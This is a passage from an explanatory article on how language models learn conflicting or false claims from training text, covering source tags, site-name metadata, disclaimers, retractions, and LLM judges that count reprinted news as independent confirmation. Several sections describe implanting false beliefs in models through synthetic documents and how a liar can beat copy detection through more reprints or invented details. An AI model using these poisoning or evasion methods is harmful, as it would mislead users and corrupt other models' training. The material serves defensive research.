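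Pham and colleagues then intervened in the models' *attention heads*, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier words. They amplified the 30 heads that contributed most to the version the model had not chosen, which made the model switch to that version in 84% to 99% of cases. For real-world facts, the same method worked in 48% to 78% of cases, probably because the models had already been trained on text that used many of those names in other contexts.

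The researchers also looked for heads that settle conflicts regardless of subject. They took the heads that were important in at least half of the cases and replaced their activity with that of a model trained without contradictions. This changed the answer in 5% to 52% of cases for invented people and 3% to 29% for real-world facts, depending on the model. They concluded that models probably have no general mechanism for resolving conflicts. A model seems to store each version separately, and the answer depends on which one the question activates more strongly. The same model could therefore give different years for Harnwick's charter depending on how the question is worded.

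The evidence for this account is incomplete. The search for a general mechanism was coarse, and the study did not intervene in the other main part of each layer, which earlier research has linked to the recall of facts. The models were also trained on the contradictions during a short period of extra training, not during ordinary pretraining on the web.

When conflicting answers appear equally often in the training data, the style of the text can also affect which one a model favours. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained Llama 2 on equal numbers of conflicting biographies in different styles. The model favoured the newspaper version over one written like a novel in 63.9% of comparisons, and correctly spelled text over misspelled text in 59.5%. An error may therefore influence a model more after a developer's program rewrites it in the style of a textbook than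 it would have on its original page.

### When the story outlasts the number

The Harnwick error involves a single year, but many false claims have several parts, and copying can preserve some while changing others. Tian and Rizoiu studied a real example from the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. According to the police, 183 people faced legal action of some kind, and 24 of them were charged over deliberately lit fires.

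The researchers trained versions of Qwen3.5 on the misleading posts, on corrected versions of the same posts or on unrelated text. The main experiment used 100 passages, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens. They then gave the models 12 prompts that asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires without mentioning the false claim.

Models trained on the misleading posts claimed in 15 of 36 answers that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for those trained on the unrelated text. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13, so a search for "183" would have missed more than half of the false answers.

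Another experiment tested the effects of the number and the wording separately. When passages said "arrests for arson", the models claimed arson arrests in 58.3% of answers if the passages gave the correct number, 24, and in 66.7% if they gave 183. The models never claimed arson arrests when the passages gave 183 but described the legal charges correctly.

Pages that give different numbers can therefore share the same error. If ten sites copy the arson story and each gets the number wrong differently, no false number becomes common, but the model learns from all ten pages that police arrested people for arson. Counting the different figures in the corpus would make the errors look independent.

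Later training on correct statements does not always repair the damage. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a game in which a model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. A fixed program then uses the answers to pick the capital from eight cities.

A model first learned false capitals and then the true ones. When asked directly, it preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of comparisons. In the game, however, its answers led to the true capital only 10.8% of the time, less than the 12.5% expected from guessing. A model that had learned only true capitals and then received the same extra training scored 88.4%.

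Correction worked much better when the false statements had appeared beside the true ones, as they usually do on the web. The corrected model scored 82.7% in the game, and across the runs it sometimes did better and sometimes worse than models that had never seen the false capitals. Each correction experiment used one model and three runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But the results suggest that contradictory pages do less lasting harm than pages that are all wrong, if the model later sees enough correct text.

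## Models trained on text that names its source

Before training, developers usually strip a web page down to its text and discard its address, date and author. A model that learns about Harnwick from such a corpus is trained on both the hotel's date and the archivist's date, with no record of which site gave which. A person who knew both sites would give the archive more weight, because its other dates have proved right. In 2023 researchers began to test whether a language model can learn to do the same if its training text names its sources.

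### Random strings as sources

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024), first released in 2023, reports the experiment that began this line of research. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller collection of text. This text contained facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced each person's name with a random alias, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, so the model could learn whom an alias stood for only from a definition. Every definition began with a *tag*, a random string of six characters that served as the name of its source. Because the tags were random, the model could not already have learned anything about them, as it could have about a real source such as Wikipedia.

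In the first stage of training, the model learned from definitions and question-answer pairs, each a separate document. For 1,000 people, the definition had the reliable tag and the answers agreed with it. One definition paired xyz with Cleopatra, and the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". For another 1,000 people, the definition had the unreliable tag and the answers contradicted it. One definition paired abc with Socrates, but the answers described someone who had lived in the UK. The true definitions helped the model answer new questions about the same aliases. The false ones slightly lowered its scores, so it had learned some of them too. The researchers suspect that seeing an alias next to a name was enough to link the two.

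The second stage used new people and contained only definitions, 320 with the reliable tag and 320 with the unreliable one. Without questions, nothing in the text showed whether a definition was true, and treating the tags differently did not help the model in training. It learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well. But when the researchers asked about the new aliases, its answers agreed more often with definitions that had the reliable tag. The gap was small but consistent over 20 runs. It was wider for the direct question "What is the name of xyz?", although the model answered that question less well overall.

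Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this *implicit meta-learning*. Meta-learning is learning how to learn, and here training on the first set of text changed how much the model absorbed from the second. It is implicit because it came from ordinary training and nobody programmed it.

The gap first became noticeable in models with one billion parameters and grew with size, possibly because larger models have learned more facts. A model can detect that the definition of abc is false only if it has already learned that Socrates did not live in the UK. In a version of the experiment that used numbers instead of people and required no outside knowledge, much smaller models trained from scratch also showed a weak gap.

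The second stage also included 320 definitions with a tag that the model had never seen. If the model had learned to trust the reliable tag, it should have absorbed less from definitions with the new tag. But it did better with the new tag on the direct question about names, and this remains unexplained. When the researchers trained a model on the text of both stages together, it did better with the reliable tag, as expected. The model trained in two stages may have learned mainly to discount the unreliable tag, but that does not explain why it did worse with a tag that had always been accurate than with one it had never seen. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training can reduce the influence of a bad source than that it can increase the influence of a good one.

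Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested imperfect tags. When the tags were unrelated to whether the definitions were true, the models ignored them. When the tags were accurate for 95% of people, the models absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though the training questions contradicted the false ones. The Harnwick resident's site is also 95% reliable, and its founding date is wrong. A model that learned to treat the site as reliable might give 1724 even if other pages in its training data supported 1742.

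### How the tag takes effect

The researchers offer a partial explanation. Each training example changes the model's weights. After the first stage, learning a definition with the reliable tag moved the weights in much the same direction as learning the answers about that person. Learning a definition with the unreliable tag moved them in a less similar direction. The researchers measured this on definitions the model had not yet seen, so the difference came from the first stage. They suspect it arises because the model trains on small batches of text. The gap shrank as they made the batches larger, but the model's scores on everything also fell, so the cause remains uncertain.

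The model probably does not look up a claim's source when it answers. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict which tag had introduced the alias from the model's internal state during a question, and it did no better than guessing. A model could therefore favour the archive's date for Harnwick without any record that the date came from the archive, and if a user asked for the source, it might invent one.

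### Two news outlets with different records

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) used sources more like those on the web. The researchers fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting accounts of what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also contained descriptions without a source, each matching one of the two outlets. An outlet's reliability was the share of these unattributed descriptions that agreed with it. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20 chatbots, for which it had seen only the two conflicting accounts.

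| Reliability of TechNews | Reliability of BusinessNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 98% |
| 90% | 10% | 100% |
| 75% | 25% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |

When neither outlet has the better record, the result can still drift from an even split, as with the 60% in the last row. At 75%, the model still chose TechNews in 92% of its answers. A model that gives its most probable answer turns a modest lead in reliability or in the number of copies into an almost fixed preference.

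The test covered only whether the model could recall what a chatbot does. When Berglund and colleagues tried to make the model behave like the chatbot as the more reliable outlet described it, the results were inconclusive.

### Newspapers that never existed

Li and colleagues, who found that Llama 2 favours newspaper style over the style of a novel, also tried to explain where such preferences come from. They trained a model on two conflicting sets of facts about 1,000 invented people, each set in a different style, then gave it pairs of short statements, one from each set. Their *preference score* is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the statement from the first style a higher probability, so 50% means no preference.

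The preference rate was 60.7% for newspapers over social media and 61.8% for scientific reports over novels. Newspaper style and scientific reports were nearly even, at 50.3%. In the Pythia family, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size, reaching 77.3% in a version with 6.9 billion parameters.

The preference varied widely between kinds of fact. Newspapers scored 80.1% against novels on birth dates but only 55.0% on employers. When Li and colleagues rewrote the test statements in the style of a novel, the average score barely changed, from 63.9% to 64.8%. But the score for birth dates fell to 57.0%, and the score for university subjects rose from 63.7% to 83.5%. A general preference for newspapers should be about equally strong for every fact in a biography, so the wording of the test statements evidently matters as well.

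Li and colleagues propose that models come to prefer text that agrees with most of the other text they learn from. Newspapers agree with the rest of the corpus more often than novels do, so a model could learn to use newspaper style as a sign of which claims to absorb. To test this with sources that had no reputation, the researchers asked GPT-4 for two lists of invented newspaper names and began biographies with "According to" and one of the names. For some people, they added unsourced biographies that supported one list or the other in a chosen ratio. For the rest, the model saw only one biography from each list.

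When both lists had equal support, the model preferred neither list's version of the people who had no extra biographies. As support for the first list grew, the model increasingly preferred that list's version of these people too. With nine-to-one support for the first list, the preference strengthened until about the tenth pass through the text and then levelled off.

In another version of the experiment, every biography cited an invented paper called *Global News*, and the support for each biography depended on whether the volume number was below or above 1,000. The model learned the difference even though the sources shared a name. The experiment did not test this, but a large model might similarly learn that one encyclopedia is right about chemistry and often wrong about local history, which a single score for the whole encyclopedia would hide.

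Li and colleagues then applied the method to the styles. Llama 2's preference for newspaper-style biographies disappeared when they and novel-style biographies had equal support, and it reversed when the novel style had nine times as much support. Agreement with other text can therefore create, erase and reverse a preference during fine-tuning. Llama 2's original preference from pretraining may have formed in the same way, but the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the experiment at that scale.

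The position of the source's name mattered in both studies. When Li and colleagues moved the newspaper's name from the beginning of each biography to the end, the model no longer separated the two groups of newspapers in its internal representations. In the experiments with aliases, models that were asked directly for a person's name showed a gap only if the tag came before that name. These results suggest that naming the source in a footnote or closing credit, as many web pages do, has little effect.

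### When copying makes a source look reliable

A source counted as reliable in these experiments if it agreed with the rest of the training text. A person would judge a source by whether other people had checked its claims, but training on text gives a model no way to tell whether a matching claim was checked or just copied. The supporting biographies in Li and colleagues' experiment were copies, made by a program that put the same five facts into different sentences, and they were enough to make the model treat an invented newspaper as reliable.

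Suppose 20 websites rewrite each article in a travel magazine, including its piece on Harnwick, while nobody copies the archive's pages and one historian independently confirms the archive's date. Then 20 of the 21 other pages that give a date (95%) agree with the magazine. If the same thing happens with other towns, the magazine will have a better record than the archive wherever the two disagree. GPT-3's answers all agreed with TechNews when TechNews's record was 90%.

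This does more harm than an ordinary repeated error. Copies make one false date common, but they also make the magazine that first printed it look more reliable, so the model may learn more from the magazine's other articles, including those that nobody copied. The archive looks less reliable, because a site that corrects popular mistakes disagrees with most pages on the points where it is most useful.

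Dong and colleagues' method also judges sources by agreement, but it gives copies less weight. Pretraining has no such step apart from deduplication, which does not remove reworded copies. The danger from copied errors is greatest on obscure subjects, such as small towns and rare diseases, where most pages may derive from a few originals.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that teaching models which sources to believe would help against misinformation, but could also give credibility to conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings, because so much other text seems to support them. None of these studies compared support from copies with support from independent reports. That comparison would require two sources with the same number of agreeing pages, where one source's pages all derive from a single page and the other's were written separately. If both sets state the same facts in varied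 words, a model has little basis for treating them differently.

### Site names in pretraining

The experiments with tags and newspapers used small collections of artificial text. In pretraining, the web address is the obvious label for a source, and crawlers already record it.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested the idea in *Physics of Language Models* by training models from scratch on biographies of invented people and measuring how many bits of knowledge each model stored per parameter. One eighth of the text was useful, and each fact in it appeared 100 times in training. The rest was junk biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million people so large that hardly any of them appeared even once. The junk cut the models' capacity for the useful facts by a factor of 20. When the researchers put the same special token at the start of every useful biography, much as "wikipedia.org" might precede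 each Wikipedia article, the junk cut capacity only by a factor of two, and with 300 appearances of each fact it no longer reduced capacity.

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can learn on their own which domains are rich in knowledge. But the useful text in their experiment differed from the junk only in that its facts were repeated often. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people many times did no damage. None of the junk biographies was false, and no two texts contradicted each other, so the experiment did not test whether models can identify accurate domains. On the real web, facts also recur because sites copy one another, so a domain could look rich in knowledge just because other sites repeat its claims.

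In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the source site, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each web document for the first 90% of training. The models did not have to predict the name. For the last 10%, the researchers left the names out so that the finished model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. An ordinary model scored 55.7% with the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

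Users could also steer the finished model with site names. On a test of common sense, it scored 54.7% without an address, 60.9% when the question followed the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it followed the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also helped. The model had learned that different kinds of sites contain different kinds of text, and it could infer the kind of site from the words in an unfamiliar address.

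In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) found a similar reduction in training data using full web addresses. Their model trained on 60 billion tokens matched an ordinary one trained on 100 billion, but only when each test question came with five worked examples. Without examples, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. They saw no gain from Gao and colleagues' method, possibly because the data and tests were different. Labelling documents by educational quality score or topic did not speed up training either.

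### Why the addresses help

Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gain. The model may learn to prioritise documents from useful sites, as Allen-Zhu and Li believe, or the addresses may help it organise a mixed corpus without teaching it which sites are better. Only the first would help with an error such as a wrong founding date.

In one test, they replaced each site name with a meaningless string, always the same one for the same site, and the gain was unchanged. So the model does not need to understand a name to benefit from it. This result fits both explanations, because a model can also learn how reliable the text marked with a random string is, as the experiment with tags showed. Labeling each document with its topic, which does not identify the source, worked almost as well as naming the site. That fits better with the idea that the labels help to sort the text.

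In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of putting parts of web addresses and other labels before each training document, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives the model's average score on nine tests for each option.

| Text placed before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7% |
| Full address | 47.7% |
| Site name only | 47.2% |
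| The part after the site name | 46.9% |
| The opening "https://" only | 46.6% |
| Quality score in three steps | 46.6% |
| Quality score in finer steps | 47.3% |
| Five meaningless tokens, the same for every document | 47.1% |

If the gain came mainly from learning which pages deserve attention, a direct quality score should work at least as well as an address, but the coarse score produced no gain and the finer one produced a smaller gain than the address. The last row is the hardest to explain by sources, because five identical tokens cannot identify a source, yet they produced a gain almost as large as the site name's. The researchers found that the model attended to these tokens differently for documents of different quality, so it may have inferred some of the quality from the text. Differences of a few tenths of a point are also close to the noise in tests of this kind.

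Full addresses help partly because they often contain words from the article's title, which makes the next words easier to predict. This explains why the training loss fell faster with addresses, but the faster drop is little evidence of what the model knows. Fan and colleagues acknowledge in *Beyond URLs* that they do not clearly understand why such labels work.

None of the main experiments in these studies tests how a model handles conflicting claims from different sites. The closest is TruthfulQA, one of the ten tests Gao and colleagues used, which asks questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. The model trained with site names scored 38.5% and the ordinary model 35.2%, which could mean that the first model relied less on sites that repeat misconceptions. But an ordinary model trained on 50% more data scored 37.8%, so most of the improvement could come from faster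 learning in general.

Including web addresses in the training text may let a model avoid choosing between the two dates. It can learn to predict 1724 after the hotel's address and 1742 after the archive's. Both predictions match the text, so training no longer penalises the model for the contradiction. This does not help a user who asks for the date without mentioning a site, unless the model has also learned which site is more reliable.

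A direct test would combine addresses with the design of the experiment on invented newspapers. A researcher could add two invented sites to a pretraining corpus. For a hundred towns, the rest of the corpus would support the dates on one site. For another hundred, only the two sites would give dates, and they would disagree. If the finished model, asked without any address, gave the supported site's dates for the second hundred, it would have learned to weigh sources under conditions close to real pretraining.

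### False claims with a disclaimer

In the experiments with tags and newspapers, a source's reputation came from its track record. On the web, people more often mark a false claim directly, with a disclaimer, a correction or a retraction notice. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examined whether such a label stops a model from absorbing the claim, as part of a study of how deeply a model can come to believe something false.

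For each false claim, they had a language model write about 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, set in a world where the claim was true. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, on the result. The 24 claims had four levels of plausibility:

- invented news from after the model's training cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries
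- false versions of earlier events, which contradict some of the model's training text
- subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air
- blatant falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square

The models usually absorbed the plausible claims thoroughly. One that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used that temperature in other tasks, including estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. When the researchers told the models that their recent training had contained something false and that they should answer from common sense, the models' belief in the claims fell only slightly. Most also continued to defend the claims through a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions.

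Training on blatant falsehoods had less robust effects. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when the researchers showed the model a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong, it identified the error. A model's other training thus protects it to some extent against claims that conflict with much of what it has learned.

Slocum and colleagues also trained models on documents that carried a disclaimer saying that the content was false. The models recognised the disclaimer when asked about it, but they still absorbed plausible false claims from the documents.

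This fits the way models train, since a page that calls a claim false still trains the model on the claim's words, as with "vegetative electron microscopy". Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw something similar in a small side experiment that replaced the random tags with the words "is" and "is not" and skipped the first stage. The models were better at naming the person behind an alias if the definition used "is". But on questions about the person's life, such as the country where they had lived, models that had learned "xyz is not Cleopatra" answered as if xyz were Cleopatra about as often as models that had learned "xyz is Cleopatra".

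The unreliable tag appeared with 1,000 definitions that other documents contradicted, so the model could learn that claims with this tag lead to wrong answers. A disclaimer labels a claim as false, but if no other text in the corpus gives the right answer, training doesn't reward the model for acting on the disclaimer. Even with that many examples, the tag only reduced how much the model absorbed from the tagged definitions.

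### Corrections and retraction notices

These results suggest that a warning label does little to keep a model from learning a false claim. Journals often leave retracted articles online under a notice so that readers can see what was withdrawn. This works for people, but a model trained on the page learns the article's claims along with the notice. Retracted articles also tend to be plausible, since they persuaded editors and reviewers. The bixonimania preprint described its subjects as made up, but an eyelid condition caused by screens is the kind of claim a model could absorb anyway.

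A retraction notice is usually placed less usefully than the disclaimers in the experiment, because it may be on a separate page from the article. Crawlers may also have copied the article long before its retraction, as could have happened with the *Cureus* article that cited bixonimania. A developer who wants to exclude the claim would do better to remove the retracted article from the corpus and keep the notice, which explains the error without presenting it at length. Journals publish their retractions, so a program could find the retracted articles in a corpus, but it would miss other articles that repeated the claim before the retraction.

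The wording of a correction probably matters too. "Harnwick did not receive its charter in 1724" repeats the wrong year without giving the right one. A sentence like "Harnwick received its charter in 1742" gives the right year, and training on several such sentences in different words should work better than training on one. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on corrected bushfire posts that said what had happened instead of labelling the false claim, and the models then rarely repeated the claim.

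A few retracted pages in a real corpus would have much less effect than the 40,000 documents that Slocum and colleagues wrote about each claim. They also fine-tuned finished models, whereas in pretraining the false documents would be scattered among billions of others, some of which might contradict them. A single retracted paper that nobody cites may have no effect on the model. The danger is greater when many articles repeated a claim before the retraction, because the notice covers only the original paper.

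To check whether a correction has worked, testers should ask about the subject as a patient or student would, without mentioning the paper or the error. The models in the disclaimer experiment could report that the documents were marked as false and still use the claim. A chatbot that correctly answers "Has this paper been retracted?" may therefore still give the paper's conclusion as fact when someone asks about the subject without naming the paper.

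## Reprinted news counted as independent confirmation

Language models also have to decide how much weight to give copies when they use several reports to judge whether a claim is true. A chatbot does this with search results, and a model that keeps learning after its release does it with incoming text. News is a good place to study the problem because newspapers reprint each other's stories every day, usually without intending to mislead.

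News agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press sell the same stories, known as *wire copy*, to many newspapers. Critics use the word *churnalism* for articles that journalists produce from wire copy or press releases with little reporting of their own. In *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues traced domestic stories in leading British newspapers to their sources and found that 60% came wholly or mainly from wire copy or publicity material. At least 19% came mainly from publicity material, some of which had reached the papers through agency stories. Many journalists regarded agency copy as authoritative, so a company's claim could gain credibility by passing through an agency. Half of the articles showed no attempt to check their main source or put it in context. These figures are almost twenty years old and cover only Britain.

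### How much news is copied

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured copying in CC-News, Common Crawl's collection of news articles. They randomly sampled 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019, published by 6,877 outlets. They ran MinHash, the method FineWeb uses to find near-copies, on the first 2,000 characters of each article and linked articles from different outlets whose estimated Jaccard similarity was 0.6 or more.

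The detector linked 37,705 articles (18.9%) to a near-copy at another outlet. The researchers joined linked articles into 12,243 groups, which they call chains. Most chains had two outlets, but 165 had more than ten. The true share of copied articles is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection. If an article had a single copy elsewhere, that copy had about the same chance of being in the sample.

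To find out what the links meant, the researchers sorted 150 linked pairs by the relation between the two articles.

| Relation | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same news-agency story | 52 |
| Newspapers with the same owner | 40 |
| Other licensed content, such as columns | 22 |
| Same press release | 8 |
| One outlet republished the other's article | 1 |
| Detector error | 27 |

In 82% of the pairs, the articles depended on each other or on a common source. All 27 errors came from shared standard text, such as login pages and paywall notices. When the researchers removed lines that occurred in at least 20 articles, the articles in 116 of the 119 pairs still linked were related, and the share of linked articles in the whole sample stayed at 18.9%. An AI assistant drafted the labels, but two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs without seeing its drafts and agreed every time on whether the articles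 were related.

Editors often change wire copy before they print it, so Metales and colleagues also tested the detector on altered articles. They removed the place line, the agency credit, the first line and the last 30% of the text from 200 articles. The detector linked 92% of these edited reprints to their originals. They then had Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter phi4 rewrite the same articles, keeping every fact, name and number. The detector linked none of these rewrites to their originals, and none of those by Meta's Llama 3.2 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 18.9% therefore leaves out thoroughly reworded articles, which include much of what critics call churnalism.

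### Four judges and three copies

In this research, a *judge* is a language model that decides whether a claim is true. Metales and colleagues tested four: Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, phi4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. They showed each judge a claim with a varying number of news reports and asked it to answer "True" or "False". Each report was the name of an invented outlet, such as the *Metro Tribune*, followed by a single sentence, such as "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima".

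The table gives the share of 80 false claims about invented people that each judge accepted. In the last two columns, the judge had a note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and therefore one source.

| Judge | 1 report | 3 copies | 10 copies | 3 differently worded reports | 3 copies with note | 10 copies with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% | 51% |
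| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Without a report, the judges accepted at most 1% of these claims. They accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, which was unavoidable because the reports were their only source for facts such as where Ta Tasken was born. Newspapers are usually right about birthplaces, so it may be reasonable for Gemini 2.5 Flash to accept a claim based on a single report. But it is a mistake to become much more confident because two other outlets printed the same sentence.

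Llama 3.2 and phi4 both counted reprinted news as independent confirmation. With three copies instead of one report, Llama 3.2 changed its answer to "True" for 52 of the 80 claims and phi4 for 55, and neither changed any answer the other way. The rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 64% to 76%, was too small to distinguish from chance. Gemini accepted differently worded reports more readily than identical ones, but different wording is weak evidence of separate reporting, as phi4's rewrites show.

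The names of the outlets also mattered. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. An owner who prints a story under several outlet names would therefore get these models to accept more claims than one who prints it repeatedly under the same name. Both models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. Prompt length doesn't explain the drop for phi4, which still accepted 93% when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports.

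The researchers repeated part of the test with "Unsure" as a third option, because a choice between only two answers could have forced the judges to guess. Copies still moved the judges from "Unsure" to "True". With one report, phi4 answered "True" for 33% of the claims and "Unsure" for the rest. With three copies, it answered "True" for 96%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of "True" answers rose from 11% to 59%.

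The judges were harder to persuade when a claim contradicted a fact they already knew, which protected them from false news but also made them slow to accept true updates. With three copies of a report, phi4 accepted 24% of false claims that contradicted well-known facts, compared with 7% without any report. Its acceptance of genuine updates to such facts rose by about as much, from 5% to 20%.

### A note treated as a warning

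Gemini 2.5 Pro responded most strongly to the note about a single source. With the note, it accepted none of the false claims backed by three copies, answering "False" to 90% of them and giving no verdict on the others. It accepted 64% of the false claims when it saw one report, so it should have accepted about 64% with the note if it treated three copies as one source. With the note, it also accepted none of the true claims about invented people.

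The note is no reason to answer "False". If three newspapers print the same wire story about Ta Tasken, the reprints may add nothing to the first report, but they don't make it less likely that Ta Tasken was born in Lima. The judge seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers don't match a count of independent sources either. It accepted 79% of the claims when the note came with three copies and 20% when it came with ten, though according to the note there was only one source in both cases.

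Other versions of the prompt support this reading. When a note said that three differently worded reports were rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell from 100% to 36%, again well below its rate for one report. A false note that three identical copies were independent reports had no significant effect. Only the notes that cast doubt on the evidence changed its answers. A table that gave the same wire-story number for each report, with no instruction, also cut acceptance to 1%.

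Forcing a choice between two answers probably exaggerated the effect. When "Unsure" was also an option, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for 89% of the claims with one report and for all of them with the note, so the gap in acceptance shrank from 64 points to 11. Even so, a developer who added such notes automatically would need them to be right, because a mistaken note would make Gemini reject true news, while phi4 and Llama 3.2 would hardly respond to it.

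### What a continual learner accepts

A *continual learner* is a model that keeps training on new text after its release. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026) studied how such a model should choose what to learn. Some methods select the most surprising text, meaning text to which the model gives a low probability. This is a reasonable way to find news, but false claims about familiar facts are surprising too. A learner of this kind absorbed 99% to 100% of the false claims about facts it already knew. Requiring a judge to approve each claim kept false claims out only to the extent that the judge was accurate.

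Metales and colleagues then tested how copies affect such a learner, using a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The simulated news consisted of 400 true facts about invented people, 100 genuine updates to known facts and 171 lies. Half of the true claims came from one independent source, 30% from two and 20% from three. Some of these claims also had reprints, in numbers taken from CC-News. Each lie appeared either as one report with ten reprints, as one report with ten reworded copies, or as reports from two sources that coordinated on the lie without copying each other.

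The simulation linked each reprint to its original with a probability of 92%, the rate measured earlier, instead of running the copy detector on text. It never linked a reworded copy. The table shows the share of claims that each rule accepted for training, averaged over three runs. Under "One per chain", the judge saw only the earliest report from each detected chain.

| Rule | True claims | Lies with reprints | Reworded lies | Coordinated lies |
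|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every claim | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wait for three reports | 25% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Wait for two chains | 50% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2, all reports | 28% | 56% | 64% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2, one per chain | 24% | 35% | 64% | 28% |
| phi4, all reports | 51% | 57% | 67% | 60% |
| phi4, one per chain | 50% | 33% | 67% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, all reports | 85% | 75% | 80% | 69% |
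| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one per chain | 84% | 65% | 80% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, all reports | 69% | 63% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one per chain | 67% | 47% | not tested | not tested |

Requiring three reports before accepting a claim meant that every copied lie was accepted and most true claims were rejected, since few true claims had three reports. The rule stopped the coordinated lies only because each had just two reports.

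Waiting for two chains resembles the newsroom rule that a story needs two independent sources. It would work if the detector never failed, but this one misses about one reprint in twelve, and a missed reprint looks like a new source. All ten reprints of a lie are linked correctly with a probability of 0.92^10, or 43%, so the chance that at least one escapes is

1 − 0.92^10 = 0.57,

which is the share of these lies that the rule accepted. The liar gains by making more copies. By the same formula, 20 reprints would succeed 81% of the time and 30 reprints 92%. The rule also rejects every true claim with a single source, which in this simulation was half of them.

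Showing a judge one report per chain worked better because a missed copy no longer determines the verdict. When a copy is missed, the judge sees two reports instead of as many as ten and may still reject the claim. For phi4, this cut acceptance of reprinted lies by 24 percentage points and acceptance of true claims by 1.6. For Llama 3.2, the drops were 22 and 4.2 points. Runs with ten repetitions instead of three gave similar results for both models and for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

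Removing copies helped Flash least, because Flash accepts a claim after one report. In tests after training, the learner's rate of false claims about invented people fell from 83% to 51% with phi4 as the judge, but only from 88% to 87% with Flash.

The learner would have trained on a smaller share of false claims with no judge than with Llama 3.2 as the judge. If it accepted everything, 25% of the claims it trained on would be false. With Llama 3.2, the share was 41% when the judge saw all reports and 33% when it saw one per chain.

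Once the learner had accepted a lie, further copies made little difference. It absorbed 86% of the lies about invented people when it trained on every copy and 83% when it accepted each claim once. In pretraining, a fact needs many copies. The learner probably needed fewer because it kept returning to a store of claims it had already accepted.

### Finding a rewritten article by its names

Detecting reworded copies requires something other than word sequences. Metales and colleagues reasoned that a rewrite keeps most of the names, dates and figures in the original, while a reporter who covers the same event separately usually finds new ones, such as another witness. They therefore measured the *novelty* of a later report compared with an earlier one:

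novelty = names, dates, figures and quotations found only in the later report ÷ all those in the later report.

If a blogger's article on Harnwick contains ten such items and eight are also in the travel magazine's article, the blogger's article has a novelty of 0.2. The program treats a report as a copy if its novelty is below 0.4.

The test flagged 91% of phi4's rewrites as copies, 81% of Llama 3.2's and 90% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. It wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of articles that two of the researchers had independently labelled as separate reports of the same event. Counting shared names and figures without the quotations worked equally well. TF-IDF, a much older method that compares the distinctive words in two texts, also worked equally well on these 100 pairs.

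An attacker can weaken the test by inventing details. When the researchers asked phi4 to add a few made-up names, numbers or quotes to each rewrite, the test caught only 74% of the rewrites. It did even worse on copying by people, recognising only 17% of 63 pairs of articles that drew on the same source, such as a press release. Journalists who rewrite a source usually add names and figures of their own, so their articles mostly pass as independent reporting. The test also ignores the claims made about the names in an article, so it would treat an article in which a minister denies a story as a copy of one in which the minister confirms it.

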